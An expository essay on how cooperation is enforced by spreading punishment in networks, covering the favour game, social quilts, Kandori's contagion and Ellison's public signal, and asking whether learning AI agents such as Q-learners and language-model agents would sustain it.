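# Cooperation enforced by spreading punishment in networks, and whether it survives among AI agents that learn

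## The question, and what it means to compute or to learn an equilibrium

Cooperation enforced by spreading punishment is an arrangement in which agents keep helping one another because a single refusal would end more than one of the refuser's relationships. In the smallest case, three agents, Ana, Ben and Carla, each exchange favours with the other two. Doing a favour immediately lowers an agent's payoff by 3. A link, meaning a standing relationship with one partner, is worth 2 to each partner, counting the future favours it will bring less those it will demand. Any two of them alone would soon stop helping each other, because refusing a favour saves 3 and loses a link worth only 2. With all three linked, if Ana refuses Ben and their link ends, each has only Carla left. Neither will give up 3 to keep a single link worth 2, so each will refuse Carla's next request, and before long no links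 will remain. Refusing Ben would therefore save Ana 3 but lose her two links worth 4 in total, so she does the favour.

*Social Capital and Social Quilts* (Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan, 2012) develops the favour game, the model behind this example, to study societies in which any two people deal with each other too rarely to sustain exchange by themselves. A cascade is the chain of further losses that follows the loss of one link.

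Ana's calculation requires her to know who is linked to whom, what a link is worth to Ben and to Carla, and that both will act in their own interest once the first link is gone. Does the arrangement still work if all three are AI agents that start without this knowledge and learn what happens when they refuse by trying it?

### Why a pair needs a future, and what a network adds

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of the temptation to refuse. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. *Cooperation in Repeated Games, Communities, and Networks* (Wolitzky, 2022) uses the following payoffs.

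| Payoff to the agent | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Agent defects | 2 | 0 |

Defecting gives a player a payoff 1 higher than cooperating does, whatever the partner does. If both players defect, each gets 0, whereas each would get 1 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

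Repetition changes this, because a partner can respond to a defection in later rounds. Players weigh future payoffs by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a payoff once for each round of delay. δ can also stand for the probability that another round takes place. The simplest way to threaten future punishment is grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. Against a partner who plays it, cooperating brings 1 in every round, for a discounted total of 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). Defecting brings 2 now and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting only if 1/(1 − δ) is at least 2, that is, if δ is at least one half.

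A threat deters only if the player who makes it would want to carry it out. Game theorists test for this with subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the strategies to be best replies to one another from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches if everyone follows them. Grim trigger passes this test because, once a defection has happened, the partner will defect forever, and the best reply to that is to defect as well. The threat in the triangle is also one the player would want to carry out. Ben refuses Carla because their link alone no longer gives him enough in return for the favour, not out of loyalty to anyone.

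Cooperation between two agents is harder to sustain when they meet rarely, just as it is when they are impatient. With δ = 0.9 per day, two agents who meet daily clear the threshold easily. If they meet every tenth day, a payoff at the next meeting is worth only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, of the same payoff today. Grim trigger then fails because defecting gains 1 today, while the lost cooperation at all later meetings is worth only 0.54. Suppose the agent has a second partner, also met every tenth day but five days out of step with the first. If that partner stops cooperating too, the loss grows by 0.91 to about 1.44, so defecting is no longer worthwhile, even though the agent is no more patient than before.

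Nava (2015), in *Repeated Games and Networks*, credits Kandori and Ellison with showing in the early 1990s that collective punishment can sustain cooperation where punishment within a pair fails. Wolitzky describes one form, used by the Maghribi traders of the medieval Mediterranean, who boycotted as a group any overseas agent who had cheated one of them. This punishes only the culprit, but it needs gossip good enough to identify the culprit. On many networks agents observe only their own partners' conduct, so the only collective punishment available may be one that spreads from partner to partner and hits bystanders along the way.

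### Computing an equilibrium

An agent that knows the game can arrive at equilibrium play by reasoning forward. Before refusing Ben, for example, it works out what Ben would then do when Carla asks him, and what Carla would do after that. Gallo, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cooperation and Cognition in Social Networks* that each further link in such a chain takes another round of reasoning about other people's reasoning. Even their human subjects, who had the rules in front of them, needed experience before they played as the theory predicts.

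Researchers have doubted how far people can carry such calculations since the prisoner's dilemma was first studied. If both players know which round is the last, they should defect in it, since no round follows. Knowing that, they should defect in the round before, and so on back to the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts that in 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play the game a hundred times, and the colleagues did not always defect. John Nash, commenting on a draft of the report, doubted that people could reason backwards through a hundred moves. Later evidence supports him, since people behave much the same in long games with a known end as in games without one, except in the last few rounds.

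Repeated games also have many equilibria, a difficulty that faster calculation does not remove. With the payoffs above, Wolitzky lists permanent defection, seventeen rounds of defection followed by grim trigger, and taking turns at exploiting each other, all stable if the players are patient enough. A proof that a network can sustain cooperation shows that nobody would gain by leaving the cooperative equilibrium once everyone is in it. It does not show how they reached that equilibrium, which is most of the problem for agents that learn.

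### Learning one

An agent that learns repeats what has paid. It needs no description of the game and no theory of the other players, only a record of what it did and what came back. Much of the research on learning and cooperation uses Q-learning, which Royal Holloway, a college of the University of London, traces to the doctoral thesis of Watkins. A Q-learner keeps a table of numbers Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. The state is whatever the agent perceives of its situation, for instance what both players did last round. After each round the agent revises one entry:

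Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + δ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the agent's new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action a′ available there. The discount factor δ means the same as before. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the new experience replaces the old estimate. A smaller α keeps more of the past (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026, *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*).

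Suppose, for example, that α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, every entry in the table starts at 5, and the partner plays grim trigger. Both players cooperated last round. If the agent now defects and receives 2, its estimate for defecting becomes 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (2 + 0.9 × 5) = 5.15. If it cooperates and receives 1, its estimate for cooperating becomes 5.05. The true values are 2 for defecting and 10 for cooperating forever, yet after one trial of each, defection looks better. This is because the punishment comes in the next state, which the agent still values at 5. The estimate for defecting can reflect the punishment only after the agent has visited that state, received poor payoffs there and lowered its estimate of the state's value.

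This is the problem of credit assignment, which means attributing a later gain or loss to the earlier action that caused it. With one partner who retaliates at once, the loss comes one round after the action. In the triangle, the delay can be much longer. Ana refuses Ben, some time later Ben refuses Carla, perhaps out of Ana's sight, and later still Carla refuses Ana. If Ana's state records only her latest dealings with Carla, her table doesn't connect Carla's refusal with her own refusal of Ben.

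An agent can correct a wrong estimate only by trying the action it currently rates lower, which is called exploration. Under the usual rule, ε-greedy, the agent acts at random with small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning converges on the true values in a fixed environment, so long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

Other learners break the condition that the environment stays fixed. Suppose Ana finds that she can defect against Ben because he has not yet learned to retaliate. By the time her estimates reflect this, Ben may have learned to, and her table will be out of date. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which places learners on a fixed network where they play their neighbours, attributes the shifting environment to all the other agents learning and exploring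 at the same time.

In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) compare computing an equilibrium with learning one. Their idealised player knows the opponent's current strategy exactly and moves towards the best reply at every step. Their Q-learners see only the last round's moves and their own rewards. When both players remember a single round, the repeated prisoner's dilemma has three equilibria of the kind they study: always defect, a version of grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates whenever the two players made the same move last time. At the Q-values that belong to each equilibrium, the expected revision is zero for both kinds of player, so a learner can in principle reach the same equilibria as the idealised player. But an actual revision differs from the expected one, and a run of chance events can reverse the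 order of two Q-values that are close together. Learners that never stop exploring therefore move between equilibria, and Meylahn and Schäfer measure the share of time they spend in each.

### Two kinds of AI learner

Q-learners are reinforcement learners, agents that adjust their behaviour by trial and error from the rewards they receive. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network can estimate the Q-values instead. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) gives a typical design. The agents are not told the rules. Each has its own small neural network, with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, and picks a random neighbour to play in every round. It explores 5% of the time and uses a discount factor of 0.99.

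In-context learners are language-model agents that adapt to the history in their prompt while their weights, the numbers set in training, stay fixed. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) trained sequence models, the broader family that includes language models, against a varied set of co-players. The trained models adjusted to each new partner within a single episode, which amounts to a fast learning process inside the slower one that had shaped the weights.

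A language-model agent can also compute, because its prompt usually describes the game. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), the agents receive the rules, a record of up to 80 past rounds and the chance of another round, typically 99%, and are told to reason in writing before they choose. Such an agent could in principle do Ana's sum without ever having refused anyone. It is hard to tell from its choices whether it does. Its training data probably included much of the enormous literature on the prisoner's dilemma, so a cooperative move may come from calculation, from the history in the prompt or from something close to recall.

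### Three things that could fail

Cooperation in the triangle lasts only if no member defects first. A calculating Ana refrains because she has worked out beforehand that refusing would leave her worse off. A reinforcement learner refrains only once its estimate for refusing has fallen below its estimate for helping, which requires refusals that lead to losses. Cooperation is weak evidence that the cascade deters an agent, since the agent may be deterred only by its immediate partner's reaction, or may have a trained habit of being helpful. A better test compares cooperation in networks where a refusal would set off further losses with cooperation in networks where it would not.

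They must also pass the punishment on. This depends on Ben, who did nothing wrong. If he keeps doing favours for Carla after losing Ana, and Carla keeps doing them for Ana, then Ana's refusal has saved her 3 and lost her 2, so she is not deterred. A calculating Ben stops because keeping his one remaining link is not worth the favour. A learner may never have had only one link before, so its estimates for that situation would be guesses, and a language model may simply keep doing favours.

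The network also has to survive while the agents learn. Agents that calculate an equilibrium need never see a cascade, but agents that learn find out about cascades by causing them, and in the favour game a destroyed link does not come back. Consider three agents that have already learned to do every favour but still choose at random 5% of the time. If half of those random choices are refusals, each agent refuses one request in forty. The chance that all three get through a hundred requests each without a single refusal is about one in two thousand. An experimenter can restore the links and start again, or gradually reduce exploration to zero during training. Deployed agents may have neither option. Meylahn and Schäfer expect deployed algorithms to keep exploring, because an algorithm that has stopped exploring cannot adapt when conditions change.

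## How one refused favour can cost an agent several relationships

In the triangle, Ana based her calculation on the cost of a favour, the value of a link and one fact about who was linked to whom. Jackson and colleagues' favour game extends that calculation to any network. It has few rules, and most of its results depend on the harshest one, which is that a refusal ends the link permanently.

### The rules and the threshold

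Time runs in short periods, and in each period at most one agent needs a favour. If two agents share a link, each has the same small probability p of asking the other in a given period. The agent who is asked can do the favour, which lowers its payoff by c, raises the other agent's by a larger amount v, and leaves the network unchanged. If it refuses, it loses nothing at the time, but the link between the two disappears permanently. New links never form. Every agent knows the whole network and sees every move.

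This version of the game comes from Gallo and colleagues, who leave out one stage of the original, in which all agents announce before each favour which links they are willing to keep. With that stage, a collapse is immediate, because links that nobody would do a favour to keep disappear before the next request. They see no harm in leaving it out, since an agent loses nothing by keeping a link and may receive a favour through it later.

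In any period a link brings an agent v with probability p and costs it c with probability p, so the agent gains p(v − c) on average. Discounted over all periods, this comes to

b = p(v − c) / (1 − δ)

For example, if δ = 0.99, p = 0.01, v = 210 and c = 110, then b = 0.01 × 100 / 0.01 = 100. An agent who refuses today loses slightly less than b, 99, because it forgoes only the gains from the next period on, but the difference is negligible when periods are short.

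An agent that refuses a favour saves c but loses b for every link that disappears because of the refusal. It therefore does the favour only if at least m links are at stake, where m is the smallest whole number for which mb is greater than c. Gallo and colleagues used b = 100 and c = 110 in their experiment, which gives m = 2. If c were 90, m would be 1, and any pair could keep exchanging favours without other links at stake. If c were 250, m would be 3. Patience and the frequency of requests affect m only through b. If agents needed favours half as often, b would fall to 50, and with c still at 110, an agent would do a favour only with at least three links at stake.

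An agent with fewer than m links never does a favour, because it has too little to lose by refusing. When m = 2, this rules out every network without a ring, since chains and branching trees end in agents with only one link. A hub with eight partners who have no other links also fails, however much the hub stands to lose, because the partners will refuse.

### Four agents

Let b = 100 and c = 110, and add a fourth agent, Dan, so that the four form a ring: Ana is linked to Ben, Ben to Carla, Carla to Dan and Dan to Ana. If Ana refuses Ben, each of them has one link left, and neither will give up 110 to keep a link worth 100. Ana's link with Dan therefore ends, and so does Ben's with Carla. Carla and Dan now have only each other, so their link ends for the same reason. Ana has saved 110 but lost two links worth 200 in total. Every agent would lose the same amount by refusing, so no one refuses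 and the ring stays intact.

Adding a link between Ana and Carla, across the ring, does not make the network safer, even though nobody loses a link and Ana and Carla now have three each. If Carla asks Ana for a favour and Ana refuses, only the new link disappears, because the ring of four is stable without it. Refusing saves Ana 110 and loses her 100, so she refuses.

The complete network, in which all four are linked to each other, fails for a similar reason. If Ana refuses Ben, the remaining links form a ring (Ana, Carla, Ben, Dan) with a diagonal between Carla and Dan. Carla and Dan would each refuse the other, as Ana did before, and the ring would survive. Ana ends with two links instead of three, so once again she loses 100 by refusing and saves 110.

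Extra links can undo cooperation because they leave the refuser with links that still work. Raising the cost of a favour can restore it. If a favour costs 250, m rises to 3, and the ring of four can't sustain cooperation because nobody in it has three links. But the complete network of four now can. After Ana refuses Ben, they each have two links left, worth 200 in total, which is too little to justify a favour costing 250. All the remaining links then collapse, and Ana loses 300.

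### Why the agents cannot simply threaten to end everything

Grim trigger, in which any refusal ends all favours among the four agents, would sustain both of the networks that failed at a cost of 110. Each agent in these networks has at least two links, so an agent that refuses loses at least 200. The threat is also subgame perfect, as it is between two players. The same argument works for any network in which each agent has at least m links.

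The threat may fail because the agents have a reason not to carry it out. In the ring with a diagonal, once Ana has refused Carla, the other four links still exist. The agents are supposed to abandon them all and end with nothing, but they could keep the ring, which they can sustain without grim trigger and which is worth 200 to each of them, including Carla. If they can talk, or simply see that they would all be better off, they will keep the ring instead of punishing Ana, and because Ana foresees this, she refuses Carla in the first place.

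Jackson and colleagues therefore count only renegotiation-proof networks, which agents can sustain with punishments they would not jointly prefer to abandon when it was time to carry them out. A total collapse meets this condition only where no smaller network could have survived. This is true of the ring of four, where each step of the cascade follows from each agent's own interest.

The requirement also excludes a more focused punishment. In the complete network, Ben, Carla and Dan might respond to Ana's refusal by cutting her off and keeping the triangle among themselves, so that she loses 300. But each of them would have two links whether they kept the triangle or formed the ring that includes Ana, so taking her back would help her and hurt none of them. Under the definition, that is enough reason to abandon the punishment. This seems too strict to me as a prediction about people, who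 might well shut out a cheat when they lose nothing by it.

### A test for any network

For larger networks the reasoning needs a procedure. Jackson and colleagues call the networks that pass it "transitively critical", and they prove that these are exactly the renegotiation-proof ones. The procedure builds a list of networks that hold, starting from the smallest:

1. Put the empty network on the list.
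2. Take the networks with one link, then those with two, and so on. In each network, pick an agent and one of its links, and delete that link.
3. Look at the networks already on the list that fit inside what remains. Discard any for which another of them gives every agent at least as many links and some agent more.
4. The link passes for that agent if at least one of the networks still in play leaves the agent at least m links worse off than before the deletion.
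5. If every link passes for both of the agents it joins, add the network to the list.

The procedure is not circular, because the network left after a deletion has fewer links than the one being tested. Here is the result for four agents when m = 2.

| Links | Network | What survives a refusal | Refuser loses | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Empty | – | – | Yes |
| 1 to 3 | Any except the triangle | Nothing | 1 link, for an agent who had only one | No |
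| 3 | Triangle | Nothing | 2 links | Yes |
| 4 | Triangle, with the fourth agent attached by one link | The triangle, if the fourth agent refuses | 1 link | No |
| 4 | Ring | Nothing | 2 links | Yes |
| 5 | Ring with a diagonal | The ring, if the refusal is across the diagonal | 1 link | No |
| 6 | Complete | A ring | 1 link | No |

Four named agents can form 64 different networks. Only eight of them hold: the empty one, four triangles and three rings.

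Sometimes several networks could survive a refusal, and Step 4 requires only that one of them punish the refuser. Suppose the refusal leaves two agents who are each linked to the same three others. This network contains three rings of four agents, each leaving out one of the three, and switching from one ring to another always makes someone worse off. The agents can then settle on the ring that leaves out the refuser. Exclusion is a credible punishment because readmitting the refuser would mean dropping somebody else.

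Doing this by hand quickly becomes impractical. Nine agents can form about 69 billion networks, though an agent in a given network needs to consider only the smaller networks within it. Gallo and colleagues measure this difficulty with the cognitive complexity number, which counts the successively smaller stable networks an agent must identify to predict how a cascade will end.

### How far the damage spreads

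Many different networks pass the test, but they differ greatly in what happens if an agent refuses anyway. When m = 2, for example, nine agents could form a simple ring, or they could form four triangles, with a central one that shares each of its three agents with one of the others.

In the ring, the first refusal leaves two agents with one link each, and the collapse spreads in both directions until no links remain. In the other network, if one of the outer agents refuses its partner at the edge, each of them has only its link to the corner agent they share, and those two links are lost as well. The corner agent loses two links through no fault of its own, but it keeps its two links in the central triangle because those never depended on the ones it lost. If the refusal happens in the central triangle instead, that triangle disappears and the three outer triangles survive, no longer connected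 to each other.

| After one refusal | Ring of nine | Four triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Links before | 9 | 12 |
| Links lost | 9 | 3 |
| Agents who lose links | 9 | 3 |
| Loss to the refuser | 200 | 200 |
| Loss to all agents together | 1,800 | 600 |

The refuser loses the same amount in both networks, so a self-interested agent who understands the game has no stronger reason to do favours in the second than in the first. But the triangles protect everyone else if an agent makes a mistake.

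Jackson and colleagues call a network robust against social contagion if it is renegotiation-proof and every cascade breaks only links among the refuser and the refuser's partners. The same must be true of any smaller stable network that a cascade leaves behind. Even a ring of four is not robust, because when Ana refuses Ben, Carla loses both her links though she has no dealings with Ana.

They prove that the robust networks are exactly the social quilts. For m = 2, a social quilt is a union of triangles with no ring of more than three agents. Because each triangle can stand alone and no larger ring connects it to the others, losing one leaves the others intact. For higher values of m, the patches are larger groups of m + 1 agents, all linked to one another, which is just enough to give each member m links.

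### Support, and what 75 villages can show

No real village will be an exact quilt, but researchers can look for a simpler property, support, which every link in a quilt has. *A Typology of Social Capital and Associated Network Measures* (Jackson, 2017) defines a link as supported if the two agents it joins have at least one friend in common. The quilt theorem applies to symmetric settings, where all agents face the same costs and values, but Jackson and colleagues find that locally enforceable exchange requires support more generally.

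Support differs from the more familiar measure, clustering, which is the share of pairs of an agent's partners that are linked. Jackson gives the example of an agent whose every link is supported but whose clustering is only 1/15. Eight triangles that share one corner produce this figure. The agent at the corner has 16 partners, who make 120 pairs, and only 8 of those pairs are linked. With more triangles, the agent's clustering would approach zero, but its every link would still be supported.

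Jackson and colleagues studied favour exchange in 75 villages in rural India and found high levels of support. In their 2010 draft, they reported that about 80% of favour links were supported, while clustering was far lower. This pattern fits the theory, but it could have several other causes.

Support is higher than clustering partly because of how the two are calculated. A link counts as supported if the two households share at least one common friend, while clustering is averaged over every pair of a household's partners. In a village of 200 households with random links, averaging ten per household, clustering would be about 5%, but about 39% of links would have support by chance. Support of 80% would be well above that, but high support combined with low clustering is not by itself evidence that anyone fears a cascade.

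Triangles also form for reasons unrelated to punishment. Relatives and close neighbours tend to know the same people, and they might help one another anyway. If common friends do make exchange safer, they may do so by monitoring it, as Auerbach and Tabord-Meehan (2021) describe in *The Local Approach to Causal Inference under Network Interference*. In the favour game everyone sees every move, so nobody needs a monitor. The common friend matters there because the refuser's link with that friend will break too. A count of triangles cannot distinguish the effect of monitoring from the threat of losing further links.

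The unsupported links are also hard to interpret. About a fifth of the links in the draft's figures had no common friend behind them, which contradicts the strictest version of the theory, where every link must have one. But some of those pairs may deal with each other often enough to cooperate without a common friend, and a survey can miss a friend. An unsupported link also doesn't show that cascades fail to deter, since a ring of four has no supported links and still holds.

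In *Social Networks as Contract Enforcement*, Chandrasekhar, Kinnan and Larreguy (2018) came closer to testing whether networks affect behaviour by comparing how people cooperated with and without outside enforcement of their agreements. Without enforcement, socially close pairs still cooperated but distant pairs did not, and people cooperated more when their partners were more central in the network. It is still unclear whether close pairs cooperated because they feared losing other relationships, because they valued their relationship with each other, or because they liked each other. To isolate the first motive, an experimenter would have to keep the pair the same and vary which other relationships they would lose if theirs ended.

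### What happens when the assumptions give way

The most important assumption is that a lost link can never be restored. Suppose Ana has refused Ben and their triangle with Carla has collapsed. All three now have nothing, and each would gain 200 if they could restore it. Agents who can agree to abandon grim trigger could presumably agree to restore the triangle too. If Ana expects them to, then by refusing she loses only the benefits she misses until then. The model rules this out by letting agents renegotiate over existing links but not lost ones. That is reasonable if a refusal destroys trust permanently, but much less so if people can reconcile afterwards.

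New links with outsiders could undermine the punishment for refusing a favour, but useful ones are hard to form. If Ana could replace one of her two lost links, she would lose 100 by refusing and save 110, so she would refuse. But a new link helps her only if the other agent will do her favours. Suppose she links to two members of a network that already sustains cooperation. If either refused her, she would have one link left and would drop out, while the old network carried on. The member who refused would lose only the link to her, so neither will do her favours. A quilt of triangles can grow only when two newcomers join together, forming a new triangle with one existing member. Ana's best chance of finding a companion may be among the others who lost their links in the same cascade.

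Punishment can also involve making amends. *Seeking Relationship Support*, an unfinished draft by Miller and Tan (2018), constructs equilibria in which a guilty agent stays in the network and works harder for its innocent partners. These equilibria achieve high cooperation on all supported links, even though agents do not see everything that others do. Triangles may therefore be useful even when punishment destroys no links.

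A link in the favour game is also all or nothing, but ties in real villages can be more mixed. *Deep description of static and dynamic network ties in Honduran villages* (2026) describes households that exchange health advice, friendship and financial help while also being in conflict.

If one household refuses another a loan, their friendship may survive, preserving much of the link's value. The refusing household then loses less than b, and the cascade may never start.

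The value of a link may also depend on which other links an agent has. *Substitutability in Favor Exchange* (Çelebi, 2024) studies agents who can turn to any of several partners for the same favour, so the network determines how often two agents deal with each other and what their relationship is worth. In the triangle, once Ana and Ben no longer help each other, both will turn to Carla more often. If this raises the value of each remaining link from 100 to 120, giving up 110 to do a favour is now worthwhile even to keep a single link, and the cascade stops after the first loss. The total value of Ana's links then falls from 200 to 120 when she refuses. She loses 80 but saves 110, so the triangle no longer deters her from refusing.

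The cost of a favour varies too. An agent in a triangle does favours costing 110, but if one day a favour would cost 250, it will refuse and the triangle will collapse. *A model of informal favor exchange on networks* (Masson, Choi and colleagues, 2018) allows for this with a norm that limits the cost an agent must bear. Agents may refuse requests above the limit, but the community excludes those who refuse requests below it, and also those who fail to punish the refusers. The favour game does not need a rule against failing to punish, since its agents pass on a punishment out of self-interest.

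Every agent in the favour game sees the whole network, though some cascades would run on much less information. An agent in the ring of nine that loses a link has only one left. One link never repays a favour, so the agent refuses the next request without needing to know who started the trouble or how long the ring is. A corner agent in the quilt that loses a link in the central triangle has three left, and it needs to know which of its partners are linked to each other. Otherwise it can't work out that one of its remaining links has lost its backing while the other two are as safe as before. If it knows only that somebody has let it down, it may go on helping all three partners, which ends the punishment there, or it may stop helping all of them, which spreads the damage beyond the triangle.

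## How punishment spreads when agents see only their own partners

Agents can take part in a collective punishment even if they see only their own dealings. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can sustain cooperation even in the extreme case where each agent knows only its own experience and does not know whom it is dealing with.

### Contagion among strangers

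In Kandori's model, an even number of agents play the prisoner's dilemma forever. Each round, they are paired at random, with every pairing equally likely. An agent sees what its partner does but cannot recognise the partner, then or later, and sees nothing of the other pairs. It therefore cannot single out a cheat or break off a relationship. Each agent cooperates until a defection occurs in one of its own pairs, then defects against everyone. The resulting spread of defection is called contagion.

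Suppose Ana defects in round 1 in a population of four. Her partner, Ben, starts defecting in round 2, and so does she under the rule. With probability 1/3 they meet each other in that round, and defection doesn't spread. Otherwise one meets Carla and the other meets Dan, and all four defect from round 3. In a population of six, the first defection again produces two defectors. In any round, two defectors become four with probability 4/5, and four become six with the same probability.

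| Round | Expected defectors among four | Expected defectors among six |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 3.60 |
| 4 | 3.78 | 5.20 |
| 5 | 3.93 | 5.78 |

Everyone has become a defector after an average of 2.5 rounds in the smaller population and 3.5 in the larger. The number of defectors can double every round, so a single defection can spread to a thousand agents in ten rounds.

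### Not starting a defection

Camera and Gioffré (2014), in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria*, found a short formula for what an agent can expect if it defects from now on. They also show how to calculate the speed of the collapse, which is useful for designing experiments such as those of Camera and Casari with anonymous strangers. If k agents are defecting, including this one, the value of its future play is

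V(k) = [φ(k) · (payoff from defecting on a cooperator) + (1 − φ(k)) · (payoff when both defect)] / (1 − δ)

The weight φ(k), called the contact rate, is the discounted share of the agent's future meetings that will be with cooperators. In the payoff table given earlier, mutual defection brings 0 and defecting on a cooperator brings 2, so V(k) is twice M(k), the discounted number of cooperators the agent will still meet.

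Suppose two of four agents are defecting. Each meets a cooperator with probability 2/3, after which everyone defects. If the two defectors meet each other instead, only they are defecting in the next round. Hence M(2) = 2/3 + δ · (1/3) · M(2), which gives M(2) = 2/(3 − δ). A lone defector is certain to meet a cooperator, who then defects too, so M(1) = 1 + δ · M(2) = (3 + δ)/(3 − δ).

Cooperating forever is worth 1/(1 − δ), so Ana has no reason to start defecting if this is at least 2(3 + δ)/(3 − δ). That requires δ to be at least about 0.69. With six agents, δ must be at least about 0.74. For a fixed pair, 0.5 is enough because the punishment arrives in the next round.

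Sufficiently patient agents meet this condition in a population of any size. Each cooperator that meets a defector starts defecting too, so a defector can exploit only a limited number of cooperators, while the gains from cooperating continue indefinitely.

### Being willing to pass it on

Ana defected against Ben in round 1. Under the rule, Ben must defect in round 2, but he knows that Carla and Dan are still cooperating. If he meets one of them, defecting will hasten a collapse of cooperation that will hurt him too, while cooperating will slow it down.

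Pei's *Lecture 16* (2023) explains why proving that the rule is a Nash equilibrium does not settle Ben's problem. Nobody defects while everyone follows the rule, so the proof only has to show that no agent wants to defect first. Sequential equilibrium is a stricter test that extends subgame perfection to games where agents do not see everything. It requires each choice to be best given what the agent believes about the play it has not seen.

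With the payoffs used so far, Ben would pass the punishment on, because defecting on a cooperator immediately gains him 1. The temptation is weaker if defecting on a cooperator brings 1.2 instead of 2, and cooperating with a defector brings −0.2 instead of −1. Ana's condition is then easier to meet and holds whenever δ is at least 1/3, but Ben's is harder to meet.

Cooperating in round 2 lowers Ben's payoff by 0.2, whoever he meets. With probability 2/3 he meets a cooperator, who then keeps cooperating, while Ana turns the fourth agent into a defector. In round 3 Ben then has a one in three chance of meeting the remaining cooperator and gaining 1.2. With δ at 0.95, that chance is worth 0.38 to him in round 2. Multiplied by 2/3, this is about 0.25, more than the 0.2 he gives up. Ben does better to cooperate for another round, so he will not carry out the punishment that everyone's cooperation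 depends on.

The same calculation gives this result for any δ above 3/4. Patience makes Ana more reluctant to start a defection, but it also makes Ben more reluctant to spread one, since he cares more about the cooperation he can still save. Greater patience therefore always helps satisfy the first condition but can break the second, which makes the second harder to satisfy.

Kandori assumed that an agent loses so much by cooperating with a defector that, after meeting one defection, it does not risk cooperating. Camera and Gioffré calculate a loss that is large enough whatever the agents' patience and beliefs. In a population of N, it is N − 2 times the amount by which mutual cooperation beats mutual defection. For 100 agents, the loss is 98 times the benefit of cooperating. A smaller loss can be enough. In the example with four agents, the formula gives a loss of 2, but 0.4 would do. Still,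 getting agents to punish does become harder as the population grows. Among 100 agents, one that has just met the first defector has only a 1 in 99 chance of meeting that defector again in the next round, so the loss from cooperating with a defector hardly affects its decision.

### Ellison's signal

Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved the problem by making the punishment milder. All agents see the same random number in every round. If it is above a set threshold, they all go back to cooperating, whatever happened before. Otherwise, with probability q, the punishment continues.

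When an agent weighs the consequences of spreading defection, it now multiplies them by δq for each round of delay, because they matter only if the punishment is still going on. In the example with four agents, Ana's condition requires δq to be at least 1/3 and Ben's requires it to be at most 3/4. If δ is 0.95, a permanent punishment fails because q is 1 and δq exceeds Ben's limit. With q = 0.6, δq is 0.57 and both conditions hold. The signal makes starting a defection more attractive, as Camera and Gioffré point out, but δq is still high enough to deter Ana.

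Such a q exists for any size of temptation, loss and population, provided the agents are patient enough. Pei explains this using a q that makes an agent exactly indifferent about being the first to defect. Creating one more defector does the most damage when nobody else is defecting. Once others are defecting, many of the agents that a new defector reaches would have met a defection anyway. An agent that is indifferent about starting a contagion is therefore willing to join one.

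The signal must reach all agents at once. Min notes in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, a set of course slides on Ellison's paper, that agents only slightly prefer to cooperate even when all the others do, so they could not return to cooperation one by one.

Ellison also found a way to do without the signal. The agents divide the rounds into ten separate games, with rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on as one game and rounds 2, 12, 22 and so on as another. They punish a defection only in later rounds of the same game. With δ = 0.95, the discount factor from one round of a game to the next is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, which again lies between 1/3 and 3/4. But the punishment never ends in this version, so a single mistake eventually destroys cooperation in one of the ten games permanently. With the signal, cooperation returns after any mistake, although commitment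 types, agents that defect whatever the incentives, can disrupt the restart.

Both versions depend on punishment raising the punisher's immediate payoff, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma. Pei gives an example of buyers and sellers in which punishing can lower that payoff. A buyer gets 1 for trusting a seller who makes an effort, −1 for trusting one who doesn't, and 0 for refusing to trust. A buyer cheated in the first round believes that only one seller is cheating. The next seller is probably honest, so by refusing to trust she would give up a payoff of 1 and also spread the punishment. She therefore keeps trusting, and the punishment doesn't spread.

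Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, avoid this problem by delaying the punishment. Cheated buyers keep trusting through a long opening phase, while sellers who have cheated once keep cheating. In a later scheduled phase, every seller makes low effort and buyers are supposed to accept it, but cheated buyers refuse. Refusing in this phase benefits them immediately, and they believe so many others have also been cheated that their own refusals will make little difference.

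### News on a fixed network

*Enforcing Cooperation in Networked Societies* (Ali and Miller, 2013) models contagion on a fixed network rather than among strangers who meet at random. Agents know their partners and the whole pattern of links, but see only what happens in their own partnerships.

Each pair meets at random times and chooses how much to put at stake. If both work, each gains the stakes, s. An agent that shirks while its partner works gains more (s + s² in the main example). The temptation to shirk therefore grows faster than the benefit of working together. The highest stakes at which nobody shirks measure how much cooperation a network supports.

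Suppose all future meetings with one partner are worth ten times a meeting today. If Ana and Ben deal only with each other, cheating at stakes s gains Ana s² and loses her 10s in future cooperation, so they can sustain stakes of up to 10. Now suppose Carla is linked to both. If she saw everything and stopped cooperating with Ana as soon as Ana cheated Ben, Ana would lose 20s, and the stakes could rise to 20.

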